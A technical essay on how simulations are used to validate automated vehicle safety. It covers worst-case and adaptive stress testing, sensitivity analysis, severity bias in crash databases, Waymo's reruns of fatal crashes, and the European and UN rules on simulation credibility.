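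### Cases that nobody can stage

The main objection to trusting only validated simulations is that some severe cases cannot be tested physically. Nobody will send a real child into the path of a car at 50 km/h, or break the main coolant pipe of a working power station. A safety case limited to events that can be tested would omit some of the accidents that people most want to prevent.

Testers can approximate many of these events more closely than the objection suggests. Dummies can replace pedestrians. In the Michigan track experiments, a real car drove among virtual vehicles, so the brakes and tyres were real but nobody was in danger. A developer can also test the parts separately, such as braking on a flooded track and detection in heavy rain, and use simulation only to combine them. The developer must still assume that the parts behave the same way together as they do apart, but this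 is a much narrower assumption than that the whole simulation is right.

A strict version of the view also has the problem that most input combinations within an ordinary validated range are untested. Euro NCAP's grids vary only two quantities at a time, so a few tests at the corners provide good evidence about the cells between them. With five inputs, there are 32 combinations of lowest and highest values, and with ten there are 1,024. Testing each of the 1,024 once, at 25 runs a day, would take about 41 days and would leave the middle of the range unchecked. Everyone who uses a simulation therefore trusts it at some untested inputs, and the disagreement is about how far from the nearest test that trust should extend.

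Testers could measure how well a simulator predicts results outside its validated range. The developer would first state that range, then use the simulator to predict the results of severe cases outside it that a track crew can still stage with dummies. The crew would run those cases and a similar number from inside the range. If the predictions were correct nearly as often outside the range as inside it, and the errors grew gradually with distance from the range, some extrapolation with a margin would be reasonable. If agreement collapsed just beyond the tested inputs, simulated results there should be used only to suggest further tests.

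The experiment could be small. Testers would need about 32 runs of each kind, every one a different case, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90 to 60 per cent. At Fremont and colleagues' pace of 25 runs a day, the driving would take less than three days, plus time to change the set-up between cases. The results would apply only to that simulator and that kind of event. They could not establish whether the simulator is accurate for events too dangerous to stage, but a simulator that had already failed just outside its validated range would be a poor basis for claims about those events.

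## Whether the most severe input gives the worst outcome

Testing at the worst credible inputs relies on harm never falling as the inputs become more severe. That holds for the braking formula but not for many ordinary traffic situations, so this kind of testing can miss the worst outcome even when the simulator is perfectly accurate.

Suppose a car will reach a crossing point in 2 s unless it brakes. Its path is 2 m wide, and a pedestrian sets off towards the path from 2 m away. Ignoring the car's length, the two collide only if the pedestrian has covered between 2 and 4 m when the car arrives, which means a speed of 1 to 2 m/s. A tester who tries 0.5 m/s and 3 m/s sees both tests pass, because the slow pedestrian is still 1 m short of the path when the car arrives and the fast one is already 2 m beyond it. People normally walk at about 1.4 m/s, so here a normal walking speed causes the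 collision.

A slower car isn't necessarily safer. A car travelling at 10 m/s reaches a crossing point 20 m away after 2 s and misses a pedestrian walking at 0.5 m/s. At 4 m/s, the car would arrive after 5 s and hit the pedestrian.

Testers can sometimes control the timing so that a more severe input makes the test harder. *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation* (Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues, 2023) describes a Euro NCAP test in which a cyclist rides out from behind an obstacle. The testers set the starting positions so that a car that doesn't brake will hit the bicycle. The bicycle's speed then no longer determines whether the two would meet, and a faster bicycle makes the test harder because the car has less time to react.

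### Software that brakes harder at close range

Braking software can also give a milder case a worse outcome than a more severe one. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives a deliberately simple example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, and once a second it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the obstacle. When it detects the obstacle, the car brakes at 10 m/s² if the obstacle is within 11 m and at 3 m/s² if it is further away.

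The car avoids a collision 50 per cent of the time when it starts at 9 m/s, but only 34 per cent of the time when it starts at 8 m/s. After one second the faster car is 11 m from the obstacle and can brake hard, while the slower one is 12 m away and still brakes gently. In another example, detection improves at close range, and a car that starts 13 m from the obstacle is slightly safer than one that starts 14 m away.

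The one-second steps exaggerate the effect, but real driving software also changes its behaviour at thresholds. The accidents in Li and colleagues' junction tests happened mainly at such a change.

### Extremes in combination

Two severe values can cancel each other out. In this version of the crossing example, the pedestrian walks at 0.9 or 1.6 m/s and the car arrives after 2 or 3 s.

| Pedestrian's speed | Car arrives after 2 s | Car arrives after 3 s |
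|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | Walked 1.8 m: miss | Walked 2.7 m: collision |
| 1.6 m/s | Walked 3.2 m: collision | Walked 4.8 m: miss |

Starting from the top-left case, making the pedestrian faster causes a collision, and so does making the car later. A tester who combines the two changes, expecting an even worse outcome, gets a pass. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) warned nuclear engineers that two approximations can each be pessimistic alone without being pessimistic together. They also asked how an analyst could know which of two situations is more pessimistic, since the outcome of a nonlinear process is often impossible to foresee. Combining pessimistic assumptions sometimes removes their pessimism, although critics of worst-case testing complain that it compounds.

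Varying more inputs doesn't help if the tester uses only their extremes. Suppose one of ten inputs is the pedestrian's speed, with extremes of 0.5 and 3 m/s, and the car always arrives after 2 s. None of the 1,024 combinations of extremes produces a collision. If the tester instead drew speeds uniformly at random from that range, 40 per cent of runs would end in a collision, and the chance of ten runs all missing it would be less than 1 per cent.

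A pass at nominal values is even weaker evidence. Analysts usually call a nominal state safe if its calculated results stay within the limits. Pál and Makai propose a stricter definition, which requires the results to stay within the limits for every input value that could occur. In the table, the top-left case passes with 20 cm to spare, but a pedestrian who walked just over 0.1 m/s faster would be hit.

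Nobody can simulate every possible input value, so Pál and Makai use runs with randomly chosen values instead, as in the 59-run method for reactors. Under their formula, 297 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of cases are acceptable.

### Searching for the worst case

Testers can also search for the worst case instead of assuming they know where it is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that treat the system as a black box. An algorithm chooses inputs, runs the simulation and uses the result to choose the next inputs. The simplest task is falsification, which means finding any input that makes the system fail.

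The algorithm needs more information than a pass or a fail, so the tester gives it a quantity to minimize, often the smallest distance between the car and the other road user. In the first crossing example, a pedestrian walking at 0.5 m/s is 1 m short of the car's path when the car passes, and one walking at 0.7 m/s is 0.6 m short. The algorithm therefore tries higher speeds and soon finds the collisions that begin at 1 m/s.

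The search can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer even though a worse case exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a safer run and continuing from there.

The failure that such a search finds may be very unlikely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest one. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while a pedestrian set off at 1.4 m/s. At each time step, the algorithm chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The scoring worked as follows:

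- Each step cost more the further the chosen values were from the expected ones.
- A run without a collision cost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.
- A collision added no cost.

The run with the lowest penalty is a collision that requires as little unusual behaviour as possible. Koren and colleagues tried two search algorithms, and both found collisions, which happened because the driving program did not react to pedestrians who had not yet stepped into the road. They knew that their simple program was unsafe, so the experiment is evidence that the method can find such faults, but not that commercial software has them.

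The likelihood of a failure here comes from a model of pedestrians in which people on average hold their course and their random accelerations do not depend on the car. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians may respond to where the car is, or may not be paying attention. Pedestrians who freeze at the sight of a car could therefore be common on real streets but very rare in the model. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) notes that many simulators don't provide the probabilities the method needs, and instead fits a model of sensor errors to simulation data. The scoring also treats all collisions alike, so the most likely failure may be a light bump.

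*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar crosswalk search. The failure it found required one specific acceleration, which brought the pedestrian to the car just as the car passed. A tester who tried only the strongest and weakest accelerations could easily have missed it.

Searches of this kind tend to converge on a single failure and miss the others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Engineers can repair that failure and search again, but they won't know how many remain. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes estimating the whole distribution of failures, which also yields individual failures and the most likely one.

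### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds a failure, anyone with the same simulator can confirm it by running the case again, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Pál and Makai's 297 runs support a conclusion about 99 per cent of cases because each run is an independent random draw. The same number of runs by a search algorithm doesn't support that conclusion, because the algorithm uses earlier runs to choose each new one, and most of the runs may have been around one local minimum.

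Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how much of the input space a set of tests covers. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest region that contains no test. Dispersion works well for one input. If the failing range is 1 m/s wide and the tests are less than 1 m/s apart, at least one test will fall within it, so four evenly spaced speeds between 0.5 and 3 m/s are enough to find the collision. But ten inputs with four values each make more than a million combinations, and testers don't know beforehand how narrow the failing range is.

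A developer could measure how well its search finds faults by planting some. One engineer might alter the software so that it ignores pedestrians walking at 1.3 to 1.4 m/s on a wet road, then give the altered version to a test team that doesn't know about the change. If the team found 18 of 20 such faults within its normal budget, finding none in the real software would be good evidence that it has few faults of that kind, but it would be little evidence of that if the team had found only five.

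### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. The simplest method starts from nominal values and changes one input at a time. This finds both collisions in the table of pedestrian speeds and arrival times. It fails in the earlier braking example, where two moderately severe values were safe alone but not together.

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, come from runs in which all the inputs vary. Call the result Y, its average E and its variance V. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

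Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y).

The analyst fixes Xᵢ, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. The total-effect index also includes interactions:

STᵢ = E(V(Y | X₋ᵢ)) / V(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed.

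An input's first-order and total-effect indices can differ by as much as 1, the largest possible difference. If each collision in the pedestrian table counts as 1, each miss counts as 0, and the four cases are equally likely, the average is 0.5 at either walking speed, so the first-order index of walking speed is 0. But at any given arrival time, changing the walking speed turns a collision into a miss or a miss into a collision, so its total-effect index is 1. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that walking speed doesn't matter.

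*Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* (Khatun, Litagin and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong interaction between inputs in a simulated motorway lane change, with another vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane. The researchers scored each run by time to collision. The car's own speed had a first-order index of 0.15 and a total-effect index of 0.86, so most of its effect came through interactions with other inputs. It ranked first when the inputs were spread evenly over chosen ranges, but the other vehicle's speed ranked first when the inputs came from recordings of German motorway traffic.

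These estimates are rough. Several were negative, which is impossible for a share of variance. Even with the largest sample, the gap between the vehicles had an estimated first-order index of 0.037 and a total-effect index of 0.0001, although a total effect includes the first-order effect and so can't be smaller.

The ranking also had little to do with collisions. The gap had almost no total effect, but when the researchers looked for safe ranges, they narrowed the gap's range from 0–80 m to 64–80 m and left the car's speed range unchanged. The mismatch probably arises because time to collision becomes very large when two vehicles travel at nearly the same speed, so the difference between 50 and 500 s, both of which are safe, dominates the variance.

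Density-based indices compare whole distributions of results instead of variances. For the PAWN index, which Coppola and colleagues used, the analyst calculates F(y), the share of all runs with a result of y or less. The analyst then calculates the same share using only runs in which Xᵢ lies in a narrow band, and finds the largest difference between the two curves:

KS(Xᵢ) = maximum over y of |F(y) − F(y | Xᵢ)|.

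The index is the median or maximum of this difference over all bands. It is 0 for an input with no effect and cannot exceed 1.

Coppola and colleagues simulated emergency braking for the cyclist in the Euro NCAP test, with seven inputs and 4,000 runs. The median index was 0.365 for the bicycle's speed, 0.320 for the car's speed and 0.113 for the slope of the road. The bicycle's size and the obstacle's position had no clear effect. When they analysed only the runs that ended in failure, the car's speed ranked first. That ranking is more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent collisions, because the ranking from all runs also reflects differences among safe runs.

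About 30 per cent of the 4,000 runs failed, compared with 10 of 54 at values based on Euro NCAP's protocol, which fixes the bicycle's speed, the input with the highest overall index, at 15 km/h. Neither figure is a crash rate, because the larger set assumes a bicycle is as likely to travel at 40 km/h as at 15 km/h. Failures became more common as both speeds rose, so high speeds would be a sensible place to start a worst-case test. But even when failures rise on average, an individual case can fail at a lower speed and pass at a higher one.

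### Which outcome counts as worse

The most severe input also depends on how the tester measures harm. In the table below, a 1,500 kg car that does not brake hits either a stationary car of the same weight or a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. Delta-v is the change in velocity during the crash, assuming that the two move together afterwards.

| Collision | Time to collision at the start (s) | Impact speed (m/s) | Delta-v of the car (m/s) | Delta-v of the car or person hit (m/s) |
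|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in a car park, from 1 m away | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Into a stopped car, from 15 m away | 1.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Into a pedestrian, from 16 m away | 2.0 | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

Different measures of severity can rank the same three collisions differently: a bump in a car park, a crash into a stopped car, and a collision with a pedestrian. The bump has the shortest time to collision, and the crash into the stopped car has the highest impact speed. The pedestrian collision has the smallest delta-v for the car, although the pedestrian is by far the most likely to be badly hurt. A search that minimised time to collision could therefore lead engineers to work on parking instead of the pedestrian collision.

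Moss and colleagues use the closing speed at impact, citing earlier research that found it a good predictor of deaths. They note that delta-v accounts for the vehicles' weights. A model of injury risk would be better for comparing collisions like these if it accounts for who is hit and how well protected they are. Time to collision is still useful for ranking near misses, in which delta-v is always zero.

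A safety case may also set limits on several measures. Pál and Makai warn that testing related results separately can lead to wrong decisions about safety. If each of two limits holds in 95 per cent of cases, both may hold together in as few as 90 per cent.

### Proving or checking the assumption

Engineers can prove that harm rises steadily with severity when the result follows from a simple formula, as stopping distance does. For some systems, they can avoid assuming this. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach from a range of starting conditions. Its proofs show that certain emergency-braking scenarios with two or three vehicles are safe for ranges of speeds, positions and reaction times. Such a proof covers every value in the range, but Corso and colleagues note that formal methods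 often have difficulty with large systems.

Cleaveland and colleagues checked the assumption directly on a small model of a car that uses a neural network to detect an obstacle. They compared 17 pairs of states. In each pair, one state should have been safer because the car was slower or further from the obstacle. The model left some details open, and they tried all 11,664 ways of settling them. In 15 pairs, the supposedly safer state was at least as safe every time. In the other two, it was at least as safe in only 50 and 66 per cent of cases, probably because these pairs lay near thresholds at which the software changes how hard it brakes.

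Because of those exceptions, relying on the assumption gave a collision probability of 1.0 per cent, when the true worst case was 1.4 per cent. In larger models, the estimates were still conservative and the calculations ran about ten times as fast. An assumption that holds in most places can therefore be useful during development but too weak to support a safety claim by itself.

A developer can make a similar check without knowing how the software works inside. The developer runs a randomly drawn case, then reruns it with one input made milder. If the harsher case passes and the milder one fails, the assumption is false for that system. If 297 random pairs show no such reversal, Pál and Makai's formula gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs contain one.

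One per cent is still a lot for a driverless car, so the developer should also search for reversals, especially near thresholds where the software changes mode. If a team that reliably finds planted reversals finds none in the real software, a pass at the worst credible values is good evidence for milder cases too. If the team finds one, the developer may be able to divide the input range at the threshold and test the worst case in each part. A software update can move the thresholds, so the developer would have to repeat the check for each new version.

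## What selecting crashes by severity does to the result

Many counterfactual simulations rerun recorded crashes with a braking system added or an ADS replacing the driver. Crash databases leave out many minor crashes, so even an analyst who simulates every case in a database is selecting by severity.

### How a crash gets into the records

Three sources are common in this work, and each has its own threshold:

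- The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) investigates crashes in the Hannover and Dresden areas that injured somebody.
- The American Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) covers crashes after which at least one light vehicle needed a tow.
- SHRP2, the source of the cut-in near-crashes used to test the UN driver models, has many near-crashes and light bumps but only a few severe crashes.

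Severity also affects which crashes are selected above the threshold. Wu (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, notes that investigators are much less likely to study a mild crash in depth than a severe one.

Selecting crashes by severity does no harm if the claim covers only the kinds of crashes in the records. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) filters GIDAS for crashes that an intersection braking system is meant to address. The 925 cases available for simulation represent about 9,600 injury crashes a year, or 3 per cent of Germany's total. If a system prevented half of them in simulation, that would be evidence that it could prevent about 1.5 per cent of German injury crashes, but it would not show how the system affects minor collisions that injure nobody.

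Starting from crashes also doesn't guarantee severe inputs. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, built a rear-end test from 143 crashes recorded in China. About 31 per cent happened on wet, waterlogged or frozen roads, but the test uses a dry road because that was the most common condition. Zhou also removed outlying values, and the car in front then brakes at 1.85 m/s² at most, on average, which is gentle.

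### How the mix changes the estimate

Suppose a braking system prevents 80 per cent of mild crashes and 30 per cent of severe ones. If s is the share of severe crashes in the data, the system prevents a share

B = 0.3s + 0.8(1 − s)

of all of them. In a database with 70 per cent severe crashes, that is 45 per cent. On roads where 5 per cent of crashes are severe, it is 77.5 per cent.

The error is 32.5 percentage points, which is the difference in the share of severe crashes (0.65) multiplied by the difference in prevention rates between mild and severe crashes (0.5). It would be zero if the system worked equally well in both.

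An analyst can't call a severe database conservative without knowing how the system's benefit varies with severity. In the example above, the database makes the system look worse than it is, which a cautious regulator might accept. But if the system prevented 80 per cent of severe crashes and 30 per cent of mild ones, the estimate from the database would be 65 per cent and the true figure would be 32.5 per cent. A car that never speeds could plausibly have a pattern like this, preventing many deaths but few parking bumps.

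Reweighting can correct the mix, as it does in importance sampling. In the first example, the analyst counts each severe case as 1/14 of a case and each mild case as about 3.2, which restores the 5 per cent share and the 77.5 per cent estimate. The estimate then depends mainly on the mild cases, which make up only 30 per cent of the database. Reweighting also can't make up for cases that are missing altogether.

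### Rebuilding the full range of severity

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, tried to deal with such gaps by combining GIDAS, CISS and SHRP2. They wanted a set of crashes that represents American rear-end collisions from the lightest contact upwards. They measured severity by the delta-v of the car in front and proceeded roughly as follows:

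1. They took a reference distribution of delta-v from 132 SHRP2 and CISS crashes, which they had weighted in an earlier study.
2. They drew values from this distribution. Each value carried a weight of one, which they divided among the recorded crashes with the most similar values.
3. They added up each crash's weight. A crash that was never among the most similar got a weight of zero.
4. They repeated the weighting with the cars' speeds and the front car's braking included, for 913 crashes with data on both cars. Most of these were German.
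5. They fitted distributions to the weighted crashes, simulated new ones with a model of the driver behind, and weighted 5,000 simulated crashes to match the reference data.

The second step replaces a missing crash with the nearest recorded one. This is better than leaving a gap, but a braking system may respond differently to the substitute than it would to the missing crash.

The weighting changed the averages and also raised the correlation between the two cars' speeds five seconds before impact, from 0.53 to 0.78. An analyst who drew speeds from the unweighted crashes would therefore have combined them in unrealistic proportions. Reconstruction also adds errors. In 15 per cent of the 913 crashes, the car behind was recorded at exactly 50 km/h, probably because investigators without better evidence had assumed the speed limit.

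To validate the result, Wu and colleagues compared the simulated crashes with the reference data in 61 statistical tests. Two tests showed a significant difference, when about three would be expected by chance, but one of the two differences was large. In crashes where both cars started from a standstill (16 per cent of the total), the curves for the starting gap differed by up to 50 percentage points, because the simulated driver wouldn't pull away when the gap was small.

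The delta-v test is only limited evidence that the simulated crashes match the reference crashes. The two curves differed by up to 12 percentage points, and this difference was not statistically significant partly because the reference sample had only 130 crashes. In the braking example, a 12-point error in the share of severe crashes would shift the estimated benefit by 6 points. Wu and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two sets of crashes match.

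### Whether the difference matters

In later work, the group instead tested whether two sets of crashes are similar enough for a particular purpose. Wu's thesis reports that *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compared 866 GIDAS crashes with the 5,000 simulated ones on four measures. The two sets were close enough on only one, how hard the front car braked. Delta-v failed the equivalence test, although an ordinary significance test had found no difference in it.

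In a 2026 preprint, Wu, Sander and colleagues, in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, made the comparison depend on the system under assessment. They first ran an automatic braking system on 200 crashes drawn from the simulated set, which served as the reference, and 41 still happened. They then divided the reference crashes into five equal groups, for example by injury risk, and calculated

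θ = maximum over groups of |ΔP/P| × w,

where P is a group's share of the reference crashes, ΔP is the difference between that share and the one in the other dataset, and w is larger for groups in which people would still get hurt despite the braking system. An excess of severe crashes therefore counts heavily if the system can't prevent them. The limit for θ was 0.10.

The GIDAS crashes had a θ between 0.48 and 0.58 for injury risk, about five times the limit. They also failed on how hard the following car braked and how long before impact the crash became unavoidable. After reweighting, they passed on all four measures, with a θ of at most 0.06 for injury risk.

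That pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the weights to match injury risk, which almost guaranteed agreement on that measure. The reference set also comes largely from reweighted GIDAS crashes, so some agreement on the other measures is unsurprising too. A better check would use crashes that were not used to build the reference set.

The preprint shows that the raw German records differ from the reference in ways that should affect the estimated benefit, but it does not show by how much. The system prevented about 80 per cent of the 200 reference crashes, and the preprint gives no equivalent figure for the GIDAS crashes, raw or reweighted.

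Counting near-crashes can mislead in the opposite direction. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* explains how estimates go wrong when testers count near-crashes instead of serious injuries and deaths, and proposes a separate multiplier for each type of scenario. Suppose two types of scenario each produce 100 near-crashes, but the first also produces 10 serious crashes and the second only one. An ADS that halves both near-crashes and serious crashes in the second type alone prevents 25 per cent of all near-crashes, but only about 5 per cent of serious crashes.

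### The driver in the simulation

The benefit also depends on how the simulated people behave. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, and a warning sounds when the car is 30 m away. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², braking to a standstill takes 16.1 m. A driver who responds in 0.75 s needs 27.3 m in total and stops in time. One who responds in 1.15 s needs 33.3 m and crashes at 6.8 m/s. Whether the warning prevents this crash therefore depends on the driver model. A system that brakes automatically when the car is 20 m away prevents the crash with either driver.

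In a 2017 study of SHRP2 crashes, Bärgman, Boda and Dozza examined this effect of driver models on estimated benefits. An ADS has no driver to warn, but the analyst still needs to model the other road users, and sometimes the human who produces the crashes.

In the 2026 preprint, Wu and colleagues took the 5,000 simulated rear-end crashes, replaced the following driver with a model developed by BMW and its partners, and reran each case 2,000 times. Only about 0.08 per cent of the 10 million runs ended in a crash, and 4,349 of the 5,000 cases never produced one. The researchers caution that more runs might have produced crashes in some of those cases, and that the experiment can't establish whether the model is realistic. If the model is even roughly right, most crashes happen when a driver does something unusual in a situation the same driver would normally get through without crashing.

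### Waymo's reruns of fatal crashes

The best-known study applying crash records to a driverless car is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, all at Waymo, started from the 107 fatal crashes that Arizona recorded in the city of Chandler between 2008 and 2017. They could use 72 of these, after excluding crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph (72 km/h), among others. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

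The researchers then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. The software took 91 roles, each as either the initiator, the road user who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, or the responder, who had to react. Each simulation started early enough for the car to settle into its normal driving and was timed so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. The other vehicle never braked or swerved to avoid a crash, which generally made the test harder.

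| Role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

(In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.)

The initiator result is the more impressive number, but it comes from a less demanding test. Software that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit will not start a crash that a human started by running a light or speeding. That is a real benefit, because such driving kills people, but it is little evidence of how the software handles emergencies. The responder simulations do test emergencies, and in them the software handled other people's mistakes well.

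The comparison with human drivers is harder to interpret because every crash in the sample was fatal, so the humans scored zero by construction. Some may have been reckless, but others may have been ordinary drivers who would have avoided the crash if they had looked up half a second earlier. In the rear-end reruns, BMW's simulated human "prevented" more than 99.9 per cent of the crashes. Those crashes were mostly much milder than the ones in Chandler, so the figures aren't comparable, but they show why a high prevention rate alone doesn't establish that software drives better than people. A fairer test is to rerun the same crashes with a model of a careful human driver, as Waymo later did with NIEON.

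Scanlon and colleagues ran one version of each reconstruction, apart from varying some traffic-light timings, and did not study uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's behaviour. All the crashes happened on dry roads. The results therefore can't show how often the software would succeed if the other car arrived slightly earlier or if it were raining.

### Crashes that the humans did not have

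A sample of human crashes leaves out situations that humans handled safely but the ADS would not. Suppose humans have 100 crashes over some distance, and an ADS would prevent 90 of them but cause 15 new ones. It would have 25 crashes, a reduction of 75 per cent. If it caused 95 new ones, it would have 105 crashes and be more dangerous than the humans. Rerunning the human crashes would give a reduction of 90 per cent in both cases.

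An ADS could realistically crash in situations that human drivers handle safely. Autoware.Universe hit a simulated pedestrian in an encounter that Liu and colleagues had classed as low-risk. A human who brakes normally in that encounter leaves no crash record to rerun. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human crashes may not represent those an ADS would have if widely deployed, and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of its effect on safety.

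Defenders of the method can answer that fatal crashes do the most harm and are the hardest to study in any other way. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without one high-severity collision, so road data could provide almost no evidence about deaths. Giving severe crashes enough weight also makes the result depend less on the severity mix. In the braking example, braking prevents 45 per cent of crashes in the database and 77.5 per cent on the road. If a severe crash counts as 100 mild ones, it prevents 30 per cent of the harm in the database and 38 per cent on the road.

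This is a good reason to study fatal crashes, and a claim limited to "deaths like those in Chandler" needs no correction for milder crashes. But limiting the claim this way doesn't account for new crashes caused by an ADS, because those could also be fatal.

The size of the severity bias would be fairly easy to measure. Wu and colleagues already have a braking system, 866 GIDAS crashes, weights for those crashes and a reference set. Running the system on the GIDAS crashes and the reference set would show how far the estimates differ, and with this many crashes, a gap of 10 percentage points would usually be distinguishable from chance. To check the reference set itself, researchers would need crashes that cars recorded automatically, however light the contact, and that were not used in the weighting.

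Measuring new crashes requires records of the ADS's own collisions, including minor ones, along with the distance it drove and the human crash rate on the same roads. Analysts could also reverse Waymo's method by rerunning the ADS's crashes in simulation with a model of a careful human driver in place of the ADS. Crashes that the model avoids may be new ones that the ADS caused. Because deaths are much rarer than injuries, it will take much longer to collect enough real crashes to check the simulations of fatal ones.

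## How a safety case should report and test its choice of inputs

Correcting for a severe choice of inputs requires knowing what the choice was. An analyst can't reweight a set of crashes without knowing how they were selected, and a reviewer can't rerun the wet-road case unless the developer has disclosed the braking value of 4 m/s². European law already requires manufacturers of driverless cars to document much of this information, but not to find the tipping values, at which the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

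### What European law requires

Part 4 of the third annex to the 2022 European regulation sets out what a manufacturer must do before an approval authority can rely on its simulations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly to prepare for approving unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, but did not change Part 4.

Part 4 requires a sensitivity analysis. The manufacturer changes the simulation's parameters, finds out which ones affect the output most, and shows that it calibrated those soundly. It must also work out how uncertain the results are, allowing for uncertainty in:

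- the input data, by estimating critical inputs robustly, for example through repeated measurements;
- the model parameters, by giving a distribution or a confidence interval for critical ones that it can't pin down exactly, such as a tyre coefficient;
- the structure of the model, by putting a number on the effect of its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different models.

The manufacturer then passes all these uncertainties through the simulation together and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are.

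Model structure is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a list of input values. The braking formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. If the force builds up evenly over 0.2 s, the car needs 13.1 m instead of 12.1 m at the nominal values, and it still stops. If the force builds up over 0.6 s, as in the first UN driver model, the car needs 15.04 m and hits the pedestrian 15 m ahead, although the response time and the final braking force are the same. (That model represents a human driver, and automatic brakes ought to be faster.)

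The manufacturer must collect its evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as it uses the simulation. It must store every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval and be able to trace each result to the settings behind it. If a simulation involves chance, its runs must be exactly repeatable. The authority may check all this by reading the documents, running physical tests, or both.

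These duties concern the simulation's output, not the verdict. The European Commission says sensitivity analysis aims to find the parameters that most affect the model's results. In the braking example, an extra 0.1 s of response time adds 1 m to the distance the car needs. A sensitivity analysis would give that same figure whether the car had 3 m to spare or half a metre, but the delay causes a collision only when the car has half a metre. Part 4 also doesn't require the manufacturer to record who chose a value, or whether they had already seen the results.

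### The United Nations rules

The UN forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In a session recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. With fewer fixed tests, more depends on the inputs that manufacturers choose.

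Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. An amendment to the global regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain, or set of linked simulation tools (UNECE's *ADS*, 2026). A reviewer could then see which severe runs fall outside that scope.

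Under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The global regulation takes effect as countries write it into their own laws.

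UNECE is also preparing guidance on how to interpret both sets of rules. The May 2026 version, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), explains the requirements with examples and covers simulation credibility and safety cases. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party asked in September for a revised draft to go to the forum, which would discuss it in November and might adopt it in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before the guidance is final.

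The rules also need some revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the United Kingdom pointed out in a paper of 30 September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provisions. The American road-safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

### More rigour where more depends on the model

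Two older standards set the rigour of the checks according to what depends on the model. One is NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) describe it as covering data traceability, verification, validation and technical review throughout a model's life. They consider it best suited to models on which a lot depends, because engineers have to go through the requirements again after every change.

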